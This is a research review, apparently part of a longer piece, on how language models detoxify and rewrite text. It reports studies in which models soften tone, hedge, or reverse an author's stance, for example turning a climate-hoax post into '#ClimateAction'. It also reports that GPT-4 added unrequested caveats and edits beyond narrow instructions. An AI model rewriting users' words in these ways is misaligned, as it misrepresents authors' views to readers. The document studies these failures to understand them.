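The wording of the prompt can also make a large difference. When *LLM Polishing* changed the prompt from "polish" to "more professional", the share of the toxicity signal that survived fell from 94% to 60% for Qwen3-14B and from 42% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper didn't test "respectful", but that is a similar request, so a person who asks for a "respectful" version of an angry comment should probably expect a similar drop.

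Asking a model to keep the tone had mixed results. The researchers told both models to preserve the writer's exact attitude, including how angry or sarcastic the message sounded. Qwen3-14B preserved the whole signal, but did so by changing only 2% of the text. Changing so little works for polishing but not for detoxification, which has to remove the insults. Llama-3.1-8B still rewrote 37% of the text and preserved 64% of the signal, which is better than 42% but far from faithful.

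Some detoxification tasks explicitly require a calmer text. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition in 15 languages in which systems had to produce a faithful paraphrase "with neutral tone". "Neutral" seems to have its ordinary meaning here, so a system that removed the anger from a complaint would be following the instructions.

The best example of conflicting instructions is a prompt in *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to make 10,500 harmful Arabic posts "civil and non-offensive" but preserve their criticism and sentiment. Each model rewrote every post in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official writing, and in three everyday dialects.

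Automatic classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the original posts as negative. That share fell by 15 to 23 percentage points in the standard Arabic rewrites, but by only 2 to 7 points in the dialect rewrites. GPT-5 rewrote one obscene curse in standard Arabic as "With all due respect, I disagree with you." In Gulf Arabic, it rewrote the same curse as a statement that the other person's behavior was provocative and uncalled for.

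Human raters found that each model removed the offence about equally often in all four varieties, so leftover insults don't explain why the dialect versions stayed negative. Since the model, the post and the prompt were the same, the formality of the output language seems to have caused much of the softening. The classifiers may also score formal Arabic as less negative than it is, but all three that El-Haj used showed the same gap. If formality does soften the tone, asking a model for casual language might preserve more of the author's anger than explicitly telling it to keep the anger.

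Refusal rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *LLM Polishing*, Llama-3.1-8B declined to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, but only 1.1% when the prompt told it to keep the tone. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), by contrast, the same model refused more translation requests when guidelines told it to preserve profanity (up to 8%) than when it had no guidelines (up to 3%). Perhaps explicitly mentioning profanity makes the model more likely to refuse, while asking it to keep the tone does not. This is only a guess, because the tasks and texts also differed.

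### Newer models

The detoxification figures above come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The closest test of 2026 models used personal stories instead of toxic comments. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 stories and measured 13 features of style, such as word length and use of contractions.

All three models made the stories more formal, with longer words, fewer contractions and less use of "I" and "my". This happened whether the prompt said "improve" or just "rewrite", which is strong evidence that the shift doesn't depend on a request for better prose. When the prompt asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the changes shrank by 32% on average but still went in the same direction. The instruction was better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than at stopping them from removing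 the author's informal touches.

Formal writing can still be angry or discourteous. But a model that rewrites "I'm sick of this" as "This situation has become intolerable" removes some of the author's voice, and models probably do something similar to angry comments.

Newer models don't always make a text less emotional, either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and the density of negative words by 24% to 38%. Students who revised their own essays typically changed each density by less than 5%. But essays about self-driving cars are fairly calm, so the models had little anger to remove.

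## When does a rewrite change the author's opinion?

A rewrite can match the author's tone but change their opinion. One commenter on a local news site thinks a bike lane plan is idiotic. The rewrite "The council were dead right to pass this bike lane plan" is as blunt as the original comment, but it supports the plan. Most authors would probably rather sound too polite than appear to support something they hate.

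### Four kinds of drift

The table gives four invented rewrites of "This bike lane plan is idiotic and the council are morons for passing it."

| Kind of drift | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower intensity | This bike lane plan isn't very good and the council shouldn't have passed it. | The author still opposes the plan, but only mildly. |
| Hedging | This bike lane plan may turn out to be a mistake, and some residents might question the council's decision. | The author was certain. Now the plan is only possibly bad, and unnamed residents do the blaming. |
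| Shift towards one side | The city badly needs bike lanes, but this plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. | The author never said that the city needs bike lanes. |
| Full reversal | This bike lane plan is brave and the council deserve credit for passing it. | The author now supports the plan. |

Lower intensity and hedging often go together, but intensity is how bad the author thinks something is, while hedging affects how sure the author seems. For example, "This is probably the worst plan the council has ever passed" is hedged but still very harsh.

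A single rewrite can't show whether a tool favors one side. Suppose 0 means complete opposition to a plan and 1 means complete support. A tool that weakens every opinion might move a critic's comment from 0.2 to 0.3 and a supporter's from 0.8 to 0.7, which leaves the average at 0.5. A tool that favors the plan might also move the critic's comment to 0.3, but it would move the supporter's to 0.9. The critic's comment gets the same score from both tools, so telling them apart requires comparing many rewrites from both sides.

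Drift is avoidable if another harmless rewrite would have kept the author's opinion. The drift in all four examples in the table is avoidable, because "This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it" is harmless and keeps the author's view. A better model or prompt can fix this kind of drift. Drift is unavoidable if the text is non-detoxifiable, meaning that the opinion itself is offensive, and somebody then has to decide whether to publish anything.

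### A test of nine models on 13 topics

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* provides the most detailed measurements of avoidable drift, though it covers ordinary editing rather than detoxification. Stratis Tsirtsis of the Hasso Plattner Institute and colleagues tested eight open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families, plus OpenAI's commercial gpt-5.6-luna.

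The models had two tasks. In one, they turned a one-sentence argument from the web, on a topic such as gun control or nuclear energy, into a social media post. In the other, they improved an existing Twitter post on a topic such as feminism, atheism or Donald Trump. Their standing instructions were to keep the user's "voice and meaning", while the request itself was to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging.

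To measure opinions, the researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They used five embedding models, each of which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human-written texts in favor and, separately, for those against. The more a new text's list resembles the first average rather than the second, the closer its score is to 1. The final score combines the five models' results, with more weight on the more accurate models. It put 87% of the human-written Twitter posts on the correct side.

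Bias is the score after the rewrite minus the score before it. In one example, a feminist wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly". Llama-3.1-8B turned this into a proud declaration about standing up for equality. The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of about 0.26 in favor of feminism.

The score is imperfect because it measures how confidently the classifiers can place a text on one side, so a post that states the same opinion more clearly will score closer to 0 or 1. But the researchers aimed for equal numbers of posts from each side. Added clarity should raise the supporters' scores and lower the opponents', and these changes should roughly cancel out in the average. Any bias that remains is more likely to be a real shift in opinion.

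This bias remained for nearly every combination of model and topic. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the models favored gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and opposed atheism and the death penalty.

These directions look fairly left-wing, apart from atheism. To find out whether the models were inserting their own views, the researchers also asked each model for a statement about each topic and scored it. The models' stated opinions correlated moderately with their bias (.41). Statistically, stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in bias, so most of the variation has some other source.

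Models may change a post's stance by making it more upbeat, though the study didn't test this. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts toward favoring both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is hard to explain by political bias. An upbeat style might also explain why models that gave favorable responses about atheism shifted posts against it. Some posts labeled as against atheism are devout and grateful, so a warmer rewrite may resemble them more.

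Politics probably matters as well. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views, its bias moved in the expected direction. This suggests the score responds to opinions and not only to cheerfulness.

### How often the rewrite switched sides

The main analysis excluded every rewrite that took the opposite side from the original, because users would be unlikely to post such a rewrite. It therefore measures only drift short of reversal. This exclusion makes sense for a writing tool that shows its suggestions to the author, but a chat filter that replaces messages automatically would publish the reversals too.

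The researchers counted the reversals separately. The table gives the results for two of the models when they improved Twitter posts.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: in favor → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favor | gpt-5.6-luna: in favor → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
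| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The newer commercial model reversed the stance of far fewer posts, but both models were much more likely to make an opponent of feminism sound like a supporter than the other way round. Across the nine models, reversals mostly went in the same direction as the smaller shifts.

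In some of the published examples, the rewrite clearly changed the author's opinion. One post read "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral-3-8B took the sarcasm literally, dropped the hashtag and added "#ClimateAction". Llama-3.1-8B replaced a hashtag calling abortion murder with "#ProChoice". Another author asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and Qwen3-32B's rewrite praised her experience and resilience.

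The rates are less certain. The score put about 18% of human-written posts on feminism on the wrong side, so gpt-5.6-luna's 18.8% could include many scoring errors. Such errors are less likely to explain Gemma's 60.8%, although the score may work less well on rewritten posts. Some reversals may also be lectures. The researchers removed refusals but deliberately kept any output that could pass as a social media post, even if it moralized. A rewrite that scolds the original author's side would count as a reversal. People would have to read a sample to separate scoring errors and lectures from other reversals.

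### How small shifts could add up

Even a bias of a few hundredths could matter, because people form opinions partly from what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard mathematical model of social influence to see what happens if an AI edits people's posts.

In the model, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is a mix of their first opinion and the average opinion in the posts they read. The AI changes each post before anyone reads it.

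Suppose everyone starts at 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.3 to their first opinion and 0.7 to other people's posts. The AI turns an opinion of x into 0.8x + 0.12, which pulls every post towards 0.6. The first round goes like this:

1. Everyone writes a post at 0.4, and the AI turns it into 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.44. One rewrite has added 0.04.
2. Everyone reads posts at 0.44 and moves to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428.
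3. The next posts start at 0.428, and the AI raises them to about 0.462.

Opinions eventually settle at about 0.464, a rise of 0.064 from the starting point, or 1.6 times the effect of a single rewrite. The posts settle at about 0.491, so a population that began clearly opposed now appears almost evenly balanced.

The amplification depends on how stubborn people are. If λ is the weight people give their first opinion and m is the share of the original opinion that the AI keeps (0.8 here), the total shift equals the one-rewrite bias multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)). The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. If λ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, opinion would settle 0.033 higher, which is less than the effect of one rewrite.

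The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using shifts measured from Gemma 3 12B and assuming that 60% of users had the AI edit every post. The average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias from a single rewrite. That was the largest ratio across the settings they tried, and such a ratio can be high partly because the single-rewrite bias is small.

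The simulation shows that an average bias can matter even if every author finds the change to their own post too small to complain about. It does not show that real opinions have moved. Its users are equations, and real people might stop using a tool that misrepresents them.

A platform can also introduce a bias through its prompt. In the same study, the researchers recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the Grok model adds context to a post. They used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok supported the author's side in 35% of its claims about the first group and in more than half of its claims about the second. The researchers traced the imbalance to one instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, they found no statistically significant bias. A detoxification prompt that bans "politically sensitive material", like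 the one Yu and colleagues used, could plausibly also affect one side more than the other, although rewriting a post is a different task from explaining it.

### Essays that turned neutral

Abdulhai and colleagues found a different kind of drift, toward neutrality, in essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 100 participants to write either alone or with access to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Among participants who had the model write much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

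Access to the model was assigned randomly, but participants chose how much to use it, which weakens the comparison. People with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay. The result also comes mostly from generated text, whereas a detoxifier always starts with the author's own text. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

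The study's editing experiment is closer to detoxification. In some runs, the models were told to revise only the grammar of student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready but removed "perhaps", so the edited essay gives a reason in favor of the cars and then rejects them more confidently.

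Such edits are alarming, but they may not be typical. Abdulhai and colleagues base their main claim about grammar edits on prompts that also included an expert's feedback on the essay, which could itself call for changes to the argument. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the measured change in meaning was about three times as large with the feedback as without it. The "minimal edits" prompt is also misleadingly named, because it asked the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows rewriting every sentence. The lesson for detoxification is that even a narrow instruction can occasionally produce a serious error, but the study doesn't show how often.

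### How far this applies to toxic comments

Both studies concern general editing, so their numbers don't carry over directly to detoxification. A request to make a post "more engaging" encourages a model to strengthen an opinion, while a request to detoxify encourages it to tone the text down. Detoxified rewrites therefore probably weaken opinions more often, and strengthen them less often, than general edits do.

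Other parts of the problem are likely to be worse in toxic text. In the bike lane comment, "morons" is the insult and also expresses most of the blame, so a model that removes it has to find a harmless wording that is equally critical. Sarcasm and hostile hashtags caused some of the clearest reversals in the Twitter posts, and a model is probably more likely to remove them when its task is to detoxify the text.

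If the models' bias comes partly from an upbeat style, detoxification could also favor whichever side of a debate is more polite. Even with no political leaning, a tool that changes only hostile posts would leave most of the polite side's posts unchanged and soften more of the other side's.

There is little direct evidence on how often rewriting toxic text changes the author's opinion. Park warns that a free rewrite can depart from the author's stance and that a small edit can reverse the intent. Yu and colleagues report "frequent deviations from the original stance" in existing datasets of toxic texts and rewrites, which matters because other models learn from those pairs. Neither reports how often current models change the stance. A good test would be to give models a detoxification prompt and equally toxic posts from both sides of several debates, then have people compare the opinions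 in each post and its rewrite.

### When no harmless rewrite can keep the opinion

A better model can't solve every case. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, designed DetoxLLM with non-detoxifiable texts in mind. The system works in three steps:

1. It explains why the input is toxic.
2. It writes a non-toxic version.
3. A second model, the detector, compares the two texts and warns the user if their meanings differ.

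The user still gets a rewrite of a hateful comment, but with a warning that the meaning may have changed. The researchers trained the detector behind this warning on pairs of toxic and clean texts that a 2023 version of ChatGPT had labeled as equivalent or not.

DetoxLLM tested its paraphrase detector on two kinds of pairs. The detector should accept toxic sentences paired with human rewrites, and reject sentences that people had marked as impossible to rewrite, paired with DetoxLLM's attempts. It was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best general-purpose paraphrase detector, so the special training helped only a little.

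Even the 82.7% figure may overstate how well the detector works, because people wrote all the rewrites it should accept and a model wrote all those it should reject. Human writers often change only a word or two, so the detector could have scored well by measuring how much of the sentence had changed, without detecting whether the opinion had.

The *ParaDetox* list of texts that annotators couldn't rewrite is also doubtful. One entry complains that a name change "is a slap in their faces". That is easy to rephrase, if it needs rephrasing at all. An annotator may have marked it as impossible to rewrite because there was nothing to remove.

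An error rate of 17% would also produce many false alarms if non-detoxifiable comments were rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are non-detoxifiable and the detector makes errors equally often on both kinds. It would correctly flag about 83 of the 100 but wrongly flag about 155 of the other 900. Roughly two in three warnings would be wrong, and users would probably learn to ignore them.

More fundamentally, the detector evaluates only one of the possible rewrites. If a model turned the bike lane comment into "I love this plan", the detector should warn the user, even though the comment is easy to detoxify. The warning is useful to the user whether or not a better rewrite is possible, but the system can't use it to decide whether to try again or give up.

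### Filtering some comments and rewriting others

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, make that decision before rewriting. Some of them work at Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform. They prompt a language model to filter out a comment if it meets any of three criteria:

- The comment is so malicious that no harmless version could keep its meaning.
- Removing the toxicity would remove the comment's main content.
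- The comment is spam or gibberish.

The model then interprets each remaining comment and rewrites it. If a toxicity classifier still flags the rewrite, the model uses the failed attempt to reassess whether the comment can be detoxified, then either tries again or filters the comment out.

With DeepSeek-R1 on Xiaohongshu comments, this system had a detoxification success rate of 92%, compared with 46% for a plain request. But the 92% includes comments that were correctly filtered. Ke and colleagues also report a 73% success rate on the comments the system classified as detoxifiable. If the system filtered 71.5% of the comments and rewrote the other 28.5%, successful rewrites would make up 20.8% of the total, and adding the filtered comments would bring the success rate to 92.3%.

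The table shows the same calculation for both models and both datasets. Jigsaw is a public collection of toxic comments. The filtered shares are minimums, since they would be higher if the researchers counted some of the filtering as mistaken.

| Comments and model | Successful rewrites, plain request | Filtered by the new system | Successful rewrites, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 41% | 37% |
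| Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 72% | 21% |
| Jigsaw, Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 67% | 29% |
| Jigsaw, DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 42% | 45% |

So the new system produced fewer successful rewrites than a plain request in all four cases, and its higher score came from filtering. But some of the plain request's "successes" may have been hateful comments that the model rewrote to say something their authors didn't believe, and filtering those out would be an improvement.

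The disagreement between the two models is more worrying. DeepSeek-R1 filtered out far more of the Xiaohongshu comments than Llama did, but Llama filtered out far more of the Jigsaw comments. Both had the same criteria, so whether a comment counts as non-detoxifiable seems to depend heavily on which model classifies it.

Human judgments don't give a stable figure either. Wang and colleagues' annotators discarded 56% of their candidate texts in Chinese as too toxic to rewrite, but they were choosing examples for a dataset rather than moderating a forum.

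An example from Ke and colleagues shows how much a comment can change when a system rewrites it. The original comment says that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The first attempt still generalized about women, so the system rejected it. The final version begins "Some individuals highly regard Ivy League credentials" and adds that such prestige isn't necessarily the foundation of a successful marriage.

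If the sexist generalization was the offence, the system had to remove the claim about girls, so that part of the drift was unavoidable. But the system also hedged the author's view of marriage, which was harmless. It could have kept "I don't think marriage requires a Harvard diploma" and deleted the rest.

### Is it honest to make a hateful claim mild?

If a comment says immigrants from some country are vermin and should be driven out, a model might rewrite it as "I have some concerns about immigration from that country." The rewrite is harmless, but it expresses a different opinion, and many people who hold that opinion would be appalled by the original comment.

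The argument against publishing such a rewrite is that readers take a comment as its author's own view, so a platform that replaces a hateful view with a moderate one misleads them about the author. The rewrite may also be unfair to people with moderate concerns, because they then appear to agree with someone who wants to drive immigrants out.

An incomplete rewrite can mislead even if it isn't false. The author probably does have concerns about immigration, but someone who reads only "I have some concerns" will assume that the author's view is roughly that mild, and may answer or trust the author accordingly.

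A stronger objection is that the author may consent to the change. If a tool suggests a milder sentence and the author chooses to post it, the author has decided what to say in public, as people do whenever they hold back an opinion. So the argument applies mainly to tools that replace text automatically. A suggestion can still mislead the author if the tool presents it as the same message in cleaner words, but a warning like DetoxLLM's would fix that.

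A notice to readers helps less when the rewrite changes the author's opinion. Roblox's rephrasing notice works for profanity because readers can guess roughly what changed. If the same notice appeared beside "I have some concerns about immigration", most readers would probably assume the original contained a swear word.

Removing the comment avoids attributing to the author something they didn't write, and it is more honest to show a notice of the removal. But if the comment mixes hatred with a legitimate point, removing all of it loses that point too. If someone complains that the buses are always late and then calls the drivers vermin because of where they come from, deleting only the hateful part and marking the gap keeps the complaint about the buses without inventing a milder view of the drivers.

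When the opinion itself is hateful, removal or a marked deletion seems better than automatic replacement. For suggested rewrites, a warning is enough. Deciding which comments qualify is harder, given how much the two models in Ke and colleagues' tests disagreed. A system that filters too readily would silence people whose opinions a faithful rewrite could have kept.

Datasets need the same care, because a model trained on hateful claims paired with mild ones learns to change opinions. Khondaker and colleagues included such pairs deliberately and relied on their detector to catch the results. *LLM in the Loop* required each rewrite of a hateful post to keep the meaning and be non-toxic. No rewrite can do both if the whole message is hateful, so either the pairs that passed contain something besides hatred or the meaning check was too lenient. When the researchers tried that check on the milder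 ParaDetox texts, it agreed only moderately with an automatic similarity score, so at least some of the pairs probably teach a model to replace a hateful opinion with a milder one.

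## Is it better to change only the offensive words?

One simple way to protect an author's opinion is to let the model change only the toxic parts of a comment. A user or platform can mark those spans and tell the model to leave everything else as it is. This is called span-guided rewriting, whereas free rewriting lets the model rephrase the whole text.

Changing only the offensive words can go well or badly, even in an easy example. "This bike lane plan is idiotic and the council are morons for passing it" could become "This bike lane plan is terrible and the council are wrong for passing it", which is slightly clumsy but keeps the message. Replacing "morons" with "fools" would keep the insult. Deleting "morons" would leave "the council are for passing it", which doesn't criticize anyone.

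### Why narrow edits look safer

The offensive part of a comment is usually short. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to mark the toxic spans in about 11,000 comments from Civil Comments. The comments averaged 208 characters, and each continuous marked span averaged seven. A rewriter who changes only the marked text therefore leaves nearly all of the commenter's words alone.

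Models with more freedom change more of the text. In El-Haj's Arabic dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 62% to 85% of the characters, compared with 33% in human rewrites. The comparison is rough because the human writers started with milder texts and the models had to write most of their versions in a dialect. But even in standard Arabic, GPT-5 changed 62% and Gemini 84%.

Changing more words doesn't necessarily lose more meaning, though. Three native speakers rated the rewrites of 300 posts. GPT-5's standard Arabic versions changed the fewest characters but preserved the meaning least often, at 86%. Gemini's standard Arabic versions preserved it most often, at 93%.

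The raters also found new content in 12% to 25% of the rewrites, most often in GPT-5's dialect versions. They still judged that about 92% of those versions preserved the meaning, so they must have considered most of the additions harmless. An author might object more to additions made under their own name.

### How an attack survives a narrow edit

Some comments have no offensive word to change. One example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, which has no marked span, complains about people from Portland moving to California and "ruining the culture". About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments had no span that at least two of the three annotators marked.

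Some comments have no agreed span partly because the message itself can be the offence, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues point out. But many annotators may not have found the comments toxic. In a check of 87 comments, a majority of five annotators considered only 51 toxic. The other 41% is close to the share of comments without an agreed span, so the share without a span isn't a good estimate of how often narrow edits are impossible.

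Even when a message contains an offensive word, replacing it may not help. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system guided by a list of toxic words. Given a message that demanded to know the size of someone's "boobs", the system changed the word to "breasts". The vocabulary is acceptable, but the message is still sexual harassment. The researchers would have preferred "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop", but that is a different demand. It seems better to treat the original as non-detoxifiable.

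Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured this problem in a T5 model trained on human-written pairs. The model changed every marked span in 62% of the comments that had one, but only 55% both had every span changed and passed a toxicity classifier. So about one in eight of the comments whose marked spans had all changed still counted as toxic.

The best edit can also be to words that aren't marked as offensive. One human writer changed "he's not that stupid" to "he's not stupid", which keeps the offensive word but removes the implication that he is fairly stupid. A tool that could edit only "stupid" couldn't have made this change.

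### What 31 people preferred

Park compared the two approaches directly on 60 English texts. Half came from HateXplain, and Park chose the other half by hand, avoiding slurs and explicit attacks on protected groups. Park labeled 30 texts "strong" and 30 "mild". In the HateXplain half, hate speech counted as strong and merely offensive language as mild.

Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each text twice. For the free version, the instruction was to write a "respectful and appropriate" sentence that kept the original meaning as far as possible. For the span-guided version, the prompt listed the harmful spans, with an instruction to rewrite only those.

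All 31 annotators then saw every pair in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the version that was "more appropriate as a detoxified version of the input", or said there was no clear difference. A version won a text if it received more votes than both the other version and "no clear difference".

| Texts | Free version won | Span-guided version won | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
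| Strong (30) | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild (30) | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All (60) | 39 | 15 | 6 |

Free rewriting won 65% of the texts but only 53% of the 1,860 individual votes. Span-guided rewriting got 32% of the votes, and the other 15% were for no clear difference.

The difference between strong and mild texts is surprising, because a mild comment would seem to need only a small edit. If the labels made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 8,000 samples. A mild comment may have little to soften, so a free rewrite stays close to the original, while a very hostile comment may lead the model to use diplomatic language. This is only a guess, and Park warns against using the labels to decide how a system should rewrite a comment.

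Annotators also chose one main reason for each preference. The table covers the 1,581 votes for one of the two versions.

| Main reason | Span-guided choices (600) | Free choices (981) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unnecessary changes | 41.7% | 8.1% |
| Preserves the meaning better | 26.8% | 8.6% |
| Reduces toxicity more effectively | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| The other version leaves too much harm | 3.0% | 36.0% |
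| Balances safety and meaning better | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Reads better | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No clear difference | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Removing the harm was the reason for about two-thirds of the choices in favor of free rewriting, and leaving the rest of the text alone was the reason for a similar share of the choices in favor of span-guided rewriting. Fluency hardly mattered, so smoother prose doesn't explain the preference for free rewriting.

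### Three of the comments

In one of Park's examples, the writer calls someone a "waste of space", with a swear word in front. The span-guided rewrite removed only the swear word. The free rewrite, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", won by 25 votes to 4.

The annotators were right that the narrow edit left the insult in place. But El Attar and colleagues define toxicity as vulgar wording, and by that definition the edit would be a complete success. The winning version changes the meaning by turning contempt for a person into a comment on their recent performance. If the original expresses only contempt, it is non-detoxifiable.

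Another comment calls someone "a liar and a fraud" and adds that everyone knows they are fake. The free rewrite wrongly suggested that "there might be a misunderstanding" and proposed clarifying the situation together, although the author had made an accusation and had not offered to talk.

The span-guided version, "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity", won by 23 votes to 8. It keeps the accusation but changes "everyone knows" to "some might have concerns", which makes the author sound much less certain. The edit is also fairly broad. "You're not telling the truth, and everyone knows it" would have been more faithful than either version, but the annotators could choose only between those two.

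The last example begins "That was a dumb comment" and tells the other person to think before speaking. The span-guided rewrite changed "dumb" to "thoughtful", so the author praises the comment and then scolds the person who made it. The free version, "Next time, consider your words more carefully", won by 26 votes to 4.

This is a stance reversal, like the one Laugier and colleagues found in 2021. The narrow edit failed because the model chose the wrong replacement. "That was a poor comment" would also have changed only one word but kept the criticism. So a vote against this rewrite is weak evidence about how well narrow editing would work with a better model.

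### How much weight the result can bear

Park used only one small model from 2024 and took one output from each prompt. Another output might have replaced "dumb" with something sensible. With 31 annotators, the verdict on each pair is fairly reliable, but there are only 60 texts. Nobody independently checked the strong and mild labels, and the texts within each group could differ in many other ways.

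Besides listing the spans, the span-guided prompt tells the model to edit only those spans, as Park acknowledges. The prompts also set different goals. The free prompt asks for a "respectful" sentence, while the span-guided prompt asks only for a "non-toxic" one. A model could easily take "respectful" as a request for courtesy, so the offer to clarify a misunderstanding may owe as much to that word as to the freedom to rewrite. A fairer test would use the same goal in both prompts and vary the span list and the editing limit separately.

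The test favored span-guided rewriting in one way, because people had already marked the harmful words. A real tool would have to find them itself. The best detector that Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested in 2022 scored 63 out of 100 for agreement with the human marks. Newer models may do better, but any insult they missed would stay in the comment.

### What GPT-4 changed on Wikipedia

A study of a related task shows how much a model can change when only a few words need fixing. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and its editors often fix a biased sentence by deleting an adjective or two. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 (January 2024 version) neutralize 200 sentences that Wikipedia editors had already corrected.

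They compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editors removed. Recall is the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made. Precision is the share of GPT-4's removals that the editors also made. If an editor removes only "unfortunately" and GPT-4 removes it along with three other words, recall is 100% and precision is 25%.

Average recall was 79%, but precision was only 37%. GPT-4 added or removed 13.9 words per sentence, while the editors added or removed 3.8. The editors mostly removed words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed.

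Every prompt asked for minimal changes, except the version in which GPT-4 first criticized the sentence, where this request was optional. The table shows the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to "change as few words as possible".

| Method | Told to change few words | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | No | 77% | 37% |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 67% | 47% |
| Critique, then rewrite | No | 89% | 29% |
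| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 82% | 36% |

The instruction helped, but GPT-4 then missed more of the words that the editors had removed. Even in the most precise setting, more than half of the words it removed were ones the editors had kept. When asked to write a critique first, GPT-4 caught more of the biased words but also changed more of the other text.

One sentence reported that, "unfortunately", residents of Java rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor changed only "unfortunately". After a critique, GPT-4 also changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". GPT-4's version sounds neutral, but it leaves out why residents rarely use the language.

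Two of the researchers also checked 48 rewrites by hand. They found no invented facts. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and attempts to present both sides. For example, GPT-4 rewrote a sentence about which operating systems support a feature and added that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation. The original sentence was uncontroversial, so GPT-4 apparently adds such caution even when the text contains nothing offensive.

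But the editors' version isn't always better. One sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4's "claims to treat" was more neutral. Some improvements like this would count as unnecessary changes and lower the precision score.

Readers tended to prefer GPT-4's heavier edits. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, which had been told to change few words. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They were ordinary readers rather than Wikipedia editors, and neither question was about which version kept more of the original author's wording.

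These rates don't carry over directly to detoxification. Neutralizing an encyclopedia sentence should remove the author's opinion, whereas detoxifying a comment should keep it. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. But over-editing probably does more harm in a comment, because any extra word the model changes could be part of the opinion.

Wikipedia's rules reflect a similar concern. In March 2026, volunteer editors banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, but warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning.

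### Why people can prefer free rewriting but dislike politeness

Park's annotators mostly preferred free rewriting, which gives a model more room to add courtesy. But the annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues preferred a neutral tone to a polite one by 79 to 21. These results are compatible because Park varied how much of the text the model could change, while Wang and colleagues varied the tone, and a free rewrite can still be angry.

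The questions also differed. Wang and colleagues asked about the author's intent, which counted against rewrites that added courtesy. Park asked a broader question, so annotators could give more weight to removing the insult.

The choice of texts probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues excluded hate speech and personal attacks, so a neutral rewrite was unlikely to leave anything very harmful. Park's texts included both, and some of the narrow edits left a plain insult.

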